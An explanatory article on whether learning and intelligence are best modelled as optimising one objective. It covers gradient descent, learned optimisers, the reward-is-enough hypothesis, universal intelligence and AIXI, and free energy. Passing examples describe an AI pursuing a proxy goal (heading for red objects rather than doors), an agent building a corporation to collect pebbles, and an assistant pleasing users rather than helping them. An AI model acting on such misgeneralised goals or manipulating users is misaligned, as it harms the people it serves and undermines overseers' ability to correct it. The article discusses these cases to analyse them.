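# Whether learning and intelligence are best modelled as optimisation of a single objective

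## What it means to model learning as optimisation

Optimisation is the search for the option that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. Many theories in artificial intelligence, economics and neuroscience model a learner, which may be an animal, a person or a computer program, as a system that raises or lowers a single number. The theories differ on whether that number is reward, utility, prediction error or a related quantity called free energy. Other accounts hold that a learner has several aims that no single number captures, that its aims form only as it learns, or that understanding arises between people who see a matter differently and adjust to one another.

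The dispute over which account is best has lasted partly because researchers do not agree on what intelligence is. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) reviews six candidate definitions, including success at obtaining reward, adaptation to an environment and the ability to predict, and finds that none is widely accepted. The ambiguity of the word "optimises" also prolongs the dispute, because it can describe what a learner does, the process that produced it, or what happens inside it.

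### Objectives, policies and perspectives

An *objective* is a rule that assigns one number to every possible outcome or state of a learner. To optimise is to make that number as large or as small as possible. The direction is a convention, because flipping the number's sign turns one problem into the other (*Optimization and Deep Learning*, a textbook chapter).

A *scalar* is a single number, as opposed to a vector, which is a list of numbers. Scoring options with scalars lets us rank them all, which vectors don't always allow. Suppose one journey takes 20 minutes and costs £10, and another takes 40 minutes and costs £2. The first is faster and the second is cheaper, so we can't rank them until someone decides how many pounds a minute is worth.

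A learner that acts is usually modelled as optimising its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions given its situation or history. artint.info's *Decision Processes* treats a policy as a function from states to actions. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected value in any state. With two states and two actions there are only four policies, but in chess or ordinary life there are too many to list, so a learner needs a way to find a good policy without trying each one.

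A *perspective* is a standpoint with its own information, way of representing things, or aims. A person or a part of a larger system can hold one. Two perspectives can differ even when the objective is the same. For example, a doctor and a patient may both want the patient to recover, but the doctor knows the test results and the patient knows where it hurts.

### Fitting a line

Most machine learning uses some version of *gradient descent*, which measures how steeply the objective slopes at the current settings, takes a small step downhill, and repeats. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) compares this to finding the lowest point of a landscape in the dark by letting a ball roll a little way, stopping it, and letting it roll again.

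Take two data points, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and a model y = wx with one adjustable number, w. The objective is the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the model's outputs and the data:

L(w) = ½[(2 − w)² + (4 − 2w)²] = 2.5(2 − w)²

The error's slope, or gradient, is −5(2 − w). At w = 0 the model outputs zero everywhere, the error is (4 + 16)/2 = 10, and the gradient is −10. The minus sign means the error falls as w rises. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from w. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves w from 0 to 1 and reduces the error to 2.5.

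| Step | w | Error | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | −5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.625 | −2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.156 | −1.25 |

Each step halves the distance to w = 2, where the line passes through both points and the error is zero. A learning rate of 0.5 would make too large a step, moving w from 0 to 5 and raising the error to 22.5.

This is learning only in a limited sense, but training a large neural network follows the same pattern, with a vast number of adjustable values (the parameters) instead of one. The straight line's error has a single lowest point, whereas a large network's error can have many valleys. Hanada warns that gradient descent guarantees only a local minimum, the bottom of whichever valley the ball is in.

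A person, rather than the procedure, chose squared error as the objective. Hanada's reason for it is that if measurement errors follow a bell curve of the same width at every point, the line with the least squared error is also the line under which the observed data are most probable. But he adds that preferring whatever makes the data most probable is "merely our choice and not a mathematical theorem". The designer also wants more than a low error on the given points. *Optimization and Deep Learning* distinguishes the goal of optimisation, which is to reduce error on the training data, from the goal of deep learning, which is to find a model that also works on new data. These goals differ because a network could memorise every training example and still fail on a new one.

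### Three claims about optimisation

*As-if optimisation* is behaviour that an observer can describe as maximising or minimising something, whether or not the system represents or computes that quantity. The standard example comes from physics. In 1662 Pierre de Fermat proposed that light travels between two points by the path that takes the least time. Light moves more slowly in water than in air, so a ray entering a pond bends at the surface, which shortens the slow part of the trip, and the principle gives the correct angle. (The modern version replaces "least" with "stationary": small changes to the path make almost no difference to the time.)

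The University of Virginia lecture *Fermat's Principle of Least Time* recalls that the principle once seemed mysterious, because Newton took light to be a stream of particles and it was hard to see how a particle could work out the quickest route. The wave theory explained this. A wave spreads along all the paths, and the contributions from paths close to the one of stationary time arrive nearly in step and reinforce each other, while the others largely cancel. Richard Feynman, in a passage that Nautilus quotes, said that light does check the nearby paths "in a way". But the wave doesn't store travel times, compare them and select the smallest, so a system can fit the description of a minimiser perfectly without carrying out any minimisation itself.

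The same issue arises with animals, though the mechanism is less certain. Acoustics Today's *The World Through Sound* describes a mathematician who threw a ball into the water for his corgi, Elvis, and noted where the dog left the shore to swim. He used Elvis's running and swimming speeds to calculate the entry point that would get the dog to the ball soonest, and Elvis came very close to it. Least time describes the route well, but we cannot tell from the measurement whether Elvis compared routes, learned a rule of thumb from earlier throws, or inherited one.

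As-if descriptions are also easy to produce, since for any behaviour someone can write down an objective that it maximises. Even measures designed to be more selective can be too permissive. According to *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), one published behavioural measure cannot distinguish random wandering from the pursuit of cheese when the cheese lies beyond the agent's influence.

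*Training by optimisation* is a claim about a system's history: some process adjusted the system to improve its score on an objective. In the example of the fitted line, once w has reached 2, the model only multiplies its input by two. It contains no squared error or gradient, and it would go on multiplying by two if the data changed. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because a person searched through possible designs for one that would, but which runs no search itself. The paper says that neural networks that classify images likewise do not, in general, perform optimisation, even though optimisation produced them.

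*Internal optimisation* is a claim about mechanism. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly within the system. Behaviour alone cannot show whether a system does this, because it depends on the system's internal structure. A satellite navigation device that computes the travel time of many routes and displays the quickest is an uncontroversial example. Its route minimises travel time, as the ray of light's path does, but the device finds the route by comparing alternatives. A programmer can write this search by hand, so the device needs no training.

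The harder cases are networks in which nobody programmed a search but training may have produced one. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network had learned by trial and error, without an explicit model of how the puzzle works. The researchers trained probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict from the network's internal activity which way it would next push a box off each square. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. The predicted pushes tended to form routes from boxes to targets, and in one level the network began with an appealing but infeasible route, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers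 altered the internal activity that encoded a plan, they could steer the network into forming and carrying out a different one.

That is good evidence of planning by the researchers' own standard, because the network forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on them. It is somewhat weaker evidence of an explicit objective inside the network. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) distinguishes a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from a search algorithm, which generates competing plans and selects the one with the highest value. The same caution applies to chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) trained a probe that predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network finds a single best line. A follow-up, *Understanding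 the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh future moves and found signs that the network considers several branches at once. Such look-ahead is a component of search, but a network could have it without ranking whole plans by a score.

If a trained system optimises internally, its objective may differ from the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red score the same in those mazes, so the reward does not distinguish between the two objectives. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may head for the objects.

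The distinction needs a little care when applied to animals, because the algorithm that trains a neural network usually sits outside it, whereas the processes that change an animal's synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, are part of the animal. In *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima*, Bengio (2012) proposes the "Optimization Hypothesis" that a single brain, when it learns, approximately optimises some internal objective. The hypothesis concerns slow changes in synapses, over minutes, hours or days, which he distinguishes from inference, the change in a state of mind within seconds or less. It could be true of an animal that never chooses an action by searching for the one with the highest score.

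### What would make one model the best

Chen borrows a way of judging definitions from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who thought that a proposed replacement for a vague concept, such as probability, should be judged by whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals rather than whether it is right. Carnap's tests were similarity to existing usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Exactness and simplicity favour a single objective almost by default, because few things are as exact or simple as one number, but fruitfulness depends on what the model is for.

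One purpose of modelling something as optimisation is to predict its behaviour. The principle of least time predicts the path of light very accurately, and would do so even if nobody had discovered that light travels as waves. Another purpose is to explain why an ability or tendency exists, and a model can do this while predicting behaviour badly. For example, natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring. This explains the human taste for sweet food, which, as Hanada notes, once helped people find scarce nutrition. But anyone who assumed that people today act to maximise their offspring would fail to predict contraception.

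A model can also be useful because it helps engineers build things. For this purpose, they must be able to compute the objective and improve it in small steps, whether or not any brain uses it. Squared error easily meets these requirements. But the training objective may tell an engineer little about what a finished network will do in unfamiliar conditions, as the maze with blue doors suggests. A model of the network's internal workings may be more helpful. A single-objective model might therefore be the best one for building learners but not for predicting or explaining what they do.

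### Ways to deny that there is a single objective

Critics of the single-objective model reject different parts of it. Bengio defends a version of the model, with qualifications that cover the main points of disagreement.

Some critics hold that a learner has *several objectives*, all of which may be definite and stable, and that a faithful model keeps them separate. Bengio grants that animals probably pursue multiple objectives, such as predicting what they will sense and obtaining what they need. But he replies that one brain has to make the decisions that affect all of them, so a theorist can combine them into one criterion, using weights that evolution may have set.

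A different objection is that there is *no fixed objective*, which could be true even if the learner had only one aim at any moment. Bengio observes that what counts as success for an animal depends on what other animals do, and that those animals also change through learning and evolution, so survival is not really a static objective. He sets this complication aside and suggests that the aim of understanding how the world works is much more stable.

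The remaining denial is about what to model. It holds that a model of learning should describe the interaction between learners, or between perspectives, rather than the individual. Even if each participant in a conversation had one fixed objective, modelling each one separately could leave out how they come to understand each other. Bengio restricts his hypothesis to a single learner for this reason, and later brings communication back in by treating a whole society's learning as a parallel search for better ideas. This moves the optimisation from the individual to the group. A more thorough critic would deny that the interaction has an objective at either level.

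Each of these denials can be true of one claim about optimisation and false of another. The line fitted above was trained on a single, fixed objective, without any conversation, so all three denials are false of its training. The finished line contains no objective. For a child learning to talk, nobody has written down an objective in advance, and whether one exists is an empirical question.

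## Intelligence as the maximisation of reward

Animals can have objectives that nobody designed. A squirrel's hunger, for example, is a running measure of how well it is doing, and natural selection produced it. Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn by trial and error to get more reward, models goals in general as measures of this kind. Some of its leading researchers think that pursuing a single reward could account for perception, language, social skill and the other abilities we associate with intelligence.

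### Agents, environments and rewards

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) count only a squirrel's brain as the agent, while its legs and stomach belong to the environment along with the trees. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action based on what it has observed and done so far. The environment responds with a new observation, sometimes determined partly by chance. Each observation comes with a reward, a scalar that measures progress towards the goal at that moment.

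The agent's objective is a total of these rewards over time, which researchers call the return. A common version multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If γ is 0.9 and the rewards are 0, 0 and 1, the return is 0 + 0 + 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. The same reward at the first step would be worth 1, so the agent gets a higher return by reaching it sooner. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent maximises the expected return, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

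Which of two agents is better at maximising reward can depend on how much weight future reward is given, so the objective is incomplete until someone specifies that weight. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step with one that averages 0.2 while it explores for 80 steps and then earns 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. If both continue forever and the discount factor γ is 0.95, the first agent's return is 18 and the second's is about 4.3. If γ is 0.999, the returns are 900 and about 938.

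### Two hypotheses about reward

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected total of a scalar signal that the agent receives (quoted in Bowling, Martin and colleagues, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*). This is a claim about what rewards can express. A reward of 1 for a win captures the goal of winning at chess, but it is less obvious what number would capture keeping a promise. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* specifies the conditions that goals must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the hypothesis among the field's dogmas, alongside treating learning as finding the solution to a task rather than as adaptation.

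The *reward-is-enough hypothesis*, which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton put forward in 2021, holds that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward by an agent in its environment. Either hypothesis could be true without the other. Rewards might be able to express every goal, even if an agent pursuing any one goal would develop only narrow abilities. Or some human goals might be impossible to express as rewards, even if pursuing something as simple as a full stomach would produce broad intelligence.

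In the reward-is-enough hypothesis, Silver and colleagues expect abilities to arise without anyone rewarding them directly, because they help the agent achieve some other goal. This is much stronger than the claim that a different reward could produce each ability. That claim is trivial, because in principle some reward will induce any behaviour. For example, anyone who wants a system to recognise objects can reward it for doing so.

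### How one goal could produce many abilities

The argument starts from the richness of the environment. To minimise its hunger in a real forest, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them in wind and snow, choose and remember hiding places, and mislead rivals about them. These tasks require perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence, so the squirrel needs all of these abilities to achieve a single goal.

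Silver and colleagues think a single goal explains more than a separate goal for each ability. Suppose an animal can tell crocodiles from logs. The goal of staying alive explains why it has this ability, while the goal of classifying crocodiles correctly only describes the ability. The single goal also indicates how much a mistake matters, since misclassifying a crocodile is more dangerous when the animal is swimming than when it is walking. And it explains why abilities work together, since perception, memory and planning all have to help the animal get food. An engineer who builds each ability for its own purpose still has to work out how to combine them.

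The choice of reward may hardly matter for this argument. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect many pebbles, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and eventually run a corporation. They think imitating human data would be more limiting, because the data contain only what people already do. An agent is unlikely to learn how to build a nut harvester from a large record of squirrels collecting nuts. They also argue that prediction alone is not enough, because an agent that can forecast still needs a way to choose its actions. Chen, who favours a definition of intelligence based on prediction, also finds prediction alone insufficient and adds the ability to benefit from predictions.

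"Reward is enough" gives AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, as its main example of a working system. Earlier researchers had split Go into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, with a separate objective for each, and had struggled to combine the parts. AlphaZero had a single reward, which was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new opening sequences and learned to balance influence against territory, a skill that nobody had formalised satisfactorily. In chess, the same method produced abilities suited to that game, such as exploiting the mobility of pieces.

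AlphaZero is good evidence that one sparse reward can produce many well-integrated abilities within a game. It is weaker evidence about intelligence in general, because Go has exact rules and an unambiguous winner, and a program can play itself millions of times. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, acknowledge that agents of this kind did not move from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones with many ill-defined rewards. A McGill University lecture on the paper *Reward is Enough*, which has the same title, notes that most environments in reinforcement learning research are not nearly rich enough. It suggests "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a possibly better title, which would recognise the environment's role.

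The reasoning also has a gap, because it is close to true by definition that any agent that thrives in a forest where thriving requires memory has memory. Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that succeeds in maximising its cumulative reward, perhaps with algorithms that nobody has yet discovered. This leaves open which abilities an environment requires and whether a learner can acquire them in time. A simple trick may earn as much reward as an impressive ability. For example, a squirrel that buried ten times as many nuts as it needed could get by with a poor memory.

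### Other people as part of the environment

Researchers often study social intelligence through game theory, where the usual solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Silver and colleagues instead take the viewpoint of one agent and treat the others as part of the environment it observes and influences. A reward-maximising agent will anticipate other agents' behaviour if doing so brings more reward, and it will bluff, hide information or randomise if they can learn to exploit a predictable player.

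They claim that this approach can do better than an equilibrium, because other players make mistakes. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time. A player who does so breaks even on average against everyone, including bad players. If an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two options a quarter of the time each, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. If a win adds one point and a loss subtracts one, the average gain is 0.25 points a round.

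Silver and colleagues add that the maximum expected reward is a single value, while a game can have several equilibria with different values. But this value is only well defined once we fix how the other agents behave, including how they respond to what they see. If all the agents are learning, each one's best policy depends on the policies of the others, which is why game theorists turned to equilibria. The claim is therefore more convincing as advice to one agent than as an account of what a group of learners will end up doing.

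Silver and colleagues treat language the same way, as a means of acting on other people by changing what they believe and so what they do. An agent that understands a warning of danger can avoid harm, and one that can tell a dog to fetch can obtain an object without moving. More elaborate speech helps people negotiate for food or explain how to grow it. Silver and colleagues grant that models trained only to predict text have had great success, but they think prediction leaves out much of what language is for. For example, a salesperson adjusts their words to the customer, and people facing a new disease have to say things that no existing text contains.

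This view descends from behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained speech by its history of reinforcement, though a reinforcement learning agent can also build up and use an internal state. Speakers needn't be selfish, since an agent's reward could depend on how well others fare. But on this view a conversation has no objective beyond those of the individual speakers, and to each speaker the other's beliefs are facts about the world that it can predict and change.

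### Universal intelligence

Silver and colleagues consider one reward in one rich environment. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had earlier proposed to measure intelligence across all environments at once, as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in each environment at 1, so the sum stays finite without a discount factor.

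K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. A string of a trillion zeros is simple because a short program can print it, while a random string of the same length almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more. Legg and Hutter base this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10, even though a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

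Suppose, for example, that there were only three environments, with unrealistically short programs. One rewards the agent for pressing a particular button, another rewards it for alternating between two buttons, and the third is chess.

| Environment | K | Weight | Score of a general learner | Score of a chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Alternating buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0 |
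| Chess | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.328 | 0.031 |

The general learner scores about ten times as high for intelligence, even though it is very bad at chess. Legg and Hutter similarly rate Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a simple agent that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

These scores depend on the programming language that determines K, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. In a language with chess built in, chess might have a K of 1 and the button environments 4 and 5. The chess program would then score 0.5 and the general learner about 0.13. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple reference machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, but concede that they have no elegant way to avoid that choice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie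 intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. Without the razor, giving the button environments more weight than chess needs some other justification.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, has the highest possible score. At each step, AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, given the actions it took, and gives shorter programs more weight. For each available action, it works out how much future reward each program would yield if AIXI continued to act as well as possible. It then takes the action with the highest weighted average.

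No computer can run AIXI, because no procedure can calculate K in general. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that produces a given output, we would have to rule out all the shorter ones. Some of those run for a very long time and others forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which will stop. Even if we knew K, working out the expected rewards would take far too much computation. Jan Leike and Hutter later weakened the theoretical case for AIXI by showing that an important sense in which it is optimal is subjective.

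The measure is also uncomputable, so it works as a definition but not as a test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call it "only asymptotically computable", which means roughly that longer calculations can approach the true value, but we can never know that we have reached it. A practical version could sample environments at random and test the agent in each.

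Universal intelligence gives less support to the single-objective model than it might seem to. The formula produces one number, but that number combines an agent's success at many goals, since each environment sets its own goal through its rewards. The formula also doesn't restrict how the agent works internally. AIXI is an internal optimiser because it chooses actions by comparing their expected rewards, but another agent could score well without making such comparisons.

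### Whether an agent could learn fast enough

A reward can require an ability without helping an agent learn it. For example, a lock with 20 two-position switches might release food only when every switch is in the right position. There are 1,048,576 combinations, and an agent that got no hints and never repeated one would need about half a million attempts on average, so a squirrel that depended on this food would probably starve before opening the lock.

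Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience a learner needs, and they accept that learning can fail in some specially constructed environments. They conjecture that powerful agents in complex environments will learn successfully in practice, because such agents can learn from more than reward alone. An agent can learn to predict which situations lead to reward, build a model of its environment, or watch others solve the problem. Some knowledge must also be innate. A newborn gazelle, for example, must run from a lion before it has any chance to learn about lions.

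These answers are reasonable for someone who wants to build an intelligent agent, but they attribute much of learning to predictions, models and inherited knowledge. The reward may explain why an agent needs to remember where its food is without explaining how it came to remember, which is what a model of learning has to explain.

### Whether reward becomes the agent's aim

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* is associated with a different objection, that reward may shape a system without becoming what the system aims at. For example, an agent at a fork might turn left with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its only adjustable number and starts at 0, so p is 0.5. If the agent turns left and receives a reward of 1, one standard learning rule raises θ by the learning rate times the reward times (1 − p). With a learning rate of 1, θ becomes 0.5 and p rises to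 about 0.62.

The reward has made left turns more likely, but the agent doesn't compare the two paths and, like the fitted line, has no representation of its training objective. A larger network might learn to represent and pursue a goal, but that goal could be a feature that merely accompanied reward during training, like the red doors in the maze that Hubinger and colleagues imagined.

How far the objection applies depends on the agent's design. AIXI aims at reward by definition. AlphaZero is an intermediate case, since it searches possible moves and favours those its network rates as likely to lead to a win. Those ratings are recognisably estimates of the chance of winning, but they are learned and can be wrong. Silver and colleagues allow for a gap of this kind when they note that an agent's internal reward may differ from its designer's goal while still serving it.

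The reward-is-enough hypothesis can hold even if the objection is correct, because the hypothesis concerns what abilities are for. A squirrel's memory can serve to reduce hunger whether or not the squirrel represents hunger as a quantity to minimise. But the objection does undermine a common inference from the hypothesis, that an agent trained on a reward will keep pursuing that reward when its circumstances change.

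### Where the reward comes from

In the standard protocol the reward is given, and for an artificial agent a designer supplies it. For a squirrel, Silver and colleagues suggest reducing hunger, but they say that maximising survival time, minimising pain or maximising reproductive success would yield similar abilities. This helps their argument, since intelligence then doesn't depend on a carefully chosen reward. But it also means that we can infer little from an animal's abilities about which reward it maximises, or whether it has just one. Silver and colleagues reply that a scalar can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but Peter Vamplew and colleagues dispute this.

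Robustness does little to help designers either. An agent that built a corporation to collect pebbles would be highly intelligent, but few people would want one. In their 2025 paper, Silver and Sutton address this problem, arguing that AI systems which learn mainly from human data, or from people's ratings of their answers, cannot discover strategies that the raters fail to appreciate. They propose *grounded* rewards, which are based on the consequences of an action. For example, a grounded reward for a cake recipe would come from someone who had eaten the cake, rather than from an expert who had only read the recipe. They cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that began with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking system. Whether more recent models trained by reinforcement learning support their argument is a separate, empirical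 question.

Silver and Sutton repeat the claim that one reward, if an agent pursued it effectively enough, might produce broad intelligence. But they concede that a single fixed signal doesn't seem to suit an assistant that people want to use for many different purposes. They propose a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a scalar reward. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. Optimisation then happens at two levels, with the agent pursuing the current reward while the system revises that reward to increase the user's satisfaction.

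In a footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest treating the user's feedback as the single overall objective. This keeps the mathematics of one reward, but the theory then depends heavily on what the feedback measures. A user's satisfaction may change as they learn more, and an agent that can influence the user may find it easier to please them than to help them. Silver and Sutton argue that the system could correct a bad reward step by step, for example by responding to signs of human concern long before a factory had turned the Earth's resources into paperclips. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for one another, and accept that it does not guarantee perfect alignment. Such correction also requires people to notice the problem and object while the agent still responds to them. Silver has since left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, which *Era of Experience*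 (2026) links to the ideas in the paper.

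## Learning as the reduction of prediction error

A second family of single-objective theories treats learning as the reduction of prediction error, the mismatch between what a learner expects and what happens. Prediction error can guide learning even when rewards are rare. AlphaZero received a reward only at the end of a game, and a squirrel may search for hours between nuts. But an animal senses something at every moment, and each sensation can confirm or contradict what it expected. Engineers train language models to reduce prediction error, and some neuroscientists think that perception, learning and action all serve a similar objective.

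### Predicting the next word

A language model takes in some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. If the model gave the true next token a probability of p, its error is −log₂ p bits. The error is 1 bit when p is 1/2, 2 bits when p is 1/4, and zero when p is 1. The training objective, *cross-entropy*, is the average of this error over the text.

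A model minimises cross-entropy by giving each outcome a probability equal to how often it occurs. Suppose the word after "good" is "morning" three times in four and "night" otherwise. A model that assigns probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 has an average cross-entropy of 0.81 bits, while an even split gives 1 bit. A model that assigns 99% to "morning" and 1% to "night" averages 1.67 bits, because its loss is 6.6 bits whenever the word is "night".

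Predicting text well is the same problem as compressing it. One compression method, arithmetic coding, starts with a line from 0 to 1 and gives each possible first word a stretch as long as its probability. The sender keeps the true word's stretch, divides it among the possible second words in the same way, and continues. If the first word had a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/4, the final stretch is 1/8 long, and about three binary digits can locate it. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions and recovers the words. The length of the code is therefore roughly the sum of the model's prediction errors (*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, 2026). *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that ordinary language-model training already has a "maximum-compression objective".

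The equivalence between prediction and compression works in practice. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) cites results in which the language models Llama 2 and Chinchilla, paired with arithmetic coding, compressed text and images significantly better than the best conventional methods. But the receiver must already have the model, which is far larger than most files people want to compress.

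Compression matters to a theory of intelligence because a short code has to exploit regularities in the data. Someone who knows the law of gravity can replace a long table of falling times with one formula, and someone who can add can predict the end of a worked sum. This argument resembles the one about the squirrel in its forest, but relies on rich data instead of a rich environment. It has the same gap, since predicting the data well can require an ability that the data don't help a model learn. Cross-entropy also doesn't measure the consequences of a mistake, so an error of 2 bits counts the same in a drug dose as in an adjective.

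### Surprise and free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* extends prediction from text to everything an organism senses. The *surprise* of an observation y is −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the organism's model gave y. This is the same quantity as before, but theorists usually take natural logarithms, so 1 bit becomes 0.693.

The probability comes from a *generative model*, written p(y, x), which covers observations, y, and the hidden causes, x, that might produce them. Suppose you wake to find the lawn wet, and the only possible causes are rain and a sprinkler. Your model gives a probability of 0.4 to rain and a wet lawn, and 0.1 to the sprinkler and a wet lawn. The probability of a wet lawn is therefore 0.5, and its surprise is 0.693.

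Adding up two causes is easy, but 30 causes that may each be present or absent have more than a billion combinations. As *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) explains, this often makes surprise impossible to calculate directly. A learner can instead hold an approximate belief about the causes, q(x), and calculate its *variational free energy*:

F = the average, under q, of log q(x) − log p(y, x)

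If you think it rained with probability 0.8, then F = 0.8 log(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.1) = 0.693, which equals the surprise. If you think the two causes are equally likely, then F = 0.5 log(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.916.

| Belief in rain | Belief in the sprinkler | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.916 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.916 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.525 |

Free energy is never lower than surprise. *Deep Active Inference for Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2020) rewrites the formula as the surprise plus a term that measures how far q is from the correct belief given the observation. Here the correct probability of rain is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, and free energy is the same whether q gives rain a probability of 1 or 0.5.

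Changing the belief can close this gap, but the learner has to change its model or its observations to bring free energy below 0.693. Suppose the lawn is wet nine mornings in ten. If the learner raises its probability for a wet lawn from 0.5 to 0.9, the surprise of a wet morning falls to 0.105. The surprise of a dry morning rises to 2.303, but the average surprise falls from 0.693 to 0.325.

*Predictive coding* is a hypothesis about how the brain might reduce prediction error. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) describes it as the idea that the brain consists of layers exchanging predictions and errors, and dates its formal link with free energy to 2003. If errors follow a bell curve, reducing free energy amounts to reducing squared errors, with more weight on the more reliable signals. Suppose you expect a cup to weigh 200 grams and your hand signals 300. If you give both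 equal weight, the total squared error is lowest when you estimate 250 grams. If you give your expectation four times as much weight, the weighted total is lowest at 220 grams.

### Acting to make predictions come true

*Active inference* models action as minimising the same kind of quantity, by treating preferences as expectations. For example, a person's model assigns a high probability to a body temperature near 37°C, so a reading of 35°C is surprising. They could reduce the surprise by learning to expect 35°C, but that could be fatal. They could also reduce it by putting on a coat, which helps return their temperature to the expected 37°C.

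An agent cannot calculate the surprise of observations it has not yet made, so it chooses among plans by their *expected free energy*. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) distinguishes this quantity, which governs action towards future goals, from variational free energy, which concerns past and present surprise. A plan has low expected free energy if its likely outcomes match the agent's preferences and its observations would clearly reveal their causes. Expected free energy can equivalently be written in terms of how well a plan satisfies preferences and how much information it provides. This explains why a lost driver might stop to read a map, even though reading it brings them no closer to their destination.

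*Active inference* (2019) contrasts reinforcement learning, which looks for states with high reward, with active inference, which looks for outcomes that match a preferred distribution. The two can lead to different choices. Suppose a squirrel's preferences give a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. One wood feeds it every day, and another feeds it nine days in ten. A reward maximiser that values food chooses the first wood. If the squirrel can observe everything directly, expected free energy is the mismatch between predicted and preferred outcomes, which is 0.105 in the first wood and zero in the second. A squirrel that minimises expected free energy therefore chooses the second wood, even though it goes hungry there one day in ten.

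That is a strange account of hunger, though the modeller can avoid it by setting the preference for food close to 1. The theories are also easier to translate into each other than this example suggests. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) points out that any scheme that optimises an objective can be recast as minimising surprise, if the modeller writes the best outcomes into the agent's preferences. This leaves a single quantity to minimise, but doesn't explain where the preferences came from.

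### The dark-room objection

If organisms minimise surprise, it seems they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing unpredictable would happen. Most animals do not do this, so critics conclude that the theory is wrong or incomplete.

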